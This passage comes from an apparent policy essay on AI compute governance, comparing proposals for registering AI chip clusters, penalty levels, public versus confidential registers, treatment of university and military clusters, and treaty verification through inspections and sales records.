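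Penalties would have to be large enough to matter to rich firms. New York's fine of $1,000 a day for AI developers that fail to register would cost the trading firm $365,000 a year, about 0.1% of the value of its chips. The $100,000 a day in the US Senate's data-centre reporting bill would cost it about 12% of that value a year. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act provides for up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for organisations, but those penalties are for breaking its bans and pauses and would be absurd for filing a form late. Small fines for mistakes and large ones for deliberate concealment would make more sense, since a university that discovered a forgotten server should have no reason to hide it.

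#### Whether research should get lighter treatment

The more serious objection is that these proposals could give governments control over research. The Scher draft would do so, because it would let officials refuse a training run or prohibit a line of work. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally bad. They reply that the restricted field is narrow, with perhaps tens of thousands of qualified people at most, and that AI companies racing to build superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of it. Readers who do not expect superintelligence soon will find this reply much less persuasive.

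Simple registration avoids most of this problem, so lighter requirements for universities seem better than an exemption. Universities could report once a year instead of every 90 days, keep their chips on campus, and answer questions about individual projects only if their scheduler logs showed a very large run.

### Public or confidential registers

The proposals differ on who should see the information. Under Sanders's data-centre bill, the Energy Department would publish its reports. Plan A would require data centres that train AI to put basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, in a public database. The Scher draft would send its register to the technical body. It cites a 1991 nuclear arms treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons under a classified agreement.

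Publishing the register would let journalists and researchers notice sites missing from it that a small regulator might overlook, but it would carry the same risks as a leaked chip registry. Those risks vary widely by owner. Universities usually announce their clusters, so publishing the location of 500 chips on a campus would reveal little, but a trading firm or defence agency would have much more to lose.

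Moving chips into fewer sites would make each site more valuable to spies and attackers. Scher and colleagues make clusters more vulnerable partly on purpose, because they want them to be easier to watch and, if a country breaks the treaty, easier to disable. Governments are unlikely to accept that vulnerability for their own military computers without a very strong reason to trust the treaty. For a national register, the regulator could publish the number and total capacity of clusters in each region and keep names and addresses confidential unless the owner had already made them public.

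### Whether governments would declare their own clusters

The Scher draft has no exemption for military or intelligence clusters. Each country would have to declare every covered cluster in its jurisdiction, though sensitive sites could have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign inspectors. This is stricter than the EU's energy reporting, which leaves out defence sites.

Scher and colleagues do not expect countries to believe each other's declarations. They predict that China would assume the United States was hiding chips, and vice versa. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) similarly argues that reports from AI developers do not replace outside checks. A government has more opportunity than a company to hide a cluster, because it controls the police, the customs service and the national register.

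Sales records offer some protection, since even a secret government project probably bought its chips through ordinary suppliers. But a foreign inspector who checks a sample of the records can find false entries more easily than missing ones. To notice that 10,000 chips were missing from the register, the inspector would have to compare it with total factory production, and current estimates of chip ownership are too imprecise for that. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a thorough search of ownership records would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for, enough for a cluster 100 times the size of the trading firm's. They treat this number as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

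The treaty provides for challenge inspections, which let one country demand to see a suspicious site in another. The executive council would approve these inspections, and the draft requires consensus for the council's "proactive" decisions. If approving an inspection counts as a proactive decision, the United States or China could block a visit to its own territory.

A national register has a milder version of the same problem. An AI regulator might have no right to enter a defence laboratory, so it would have to rely on inspectors general and legislative committees to check that agencies had filed complete entries, including sealed entries for secret sites.
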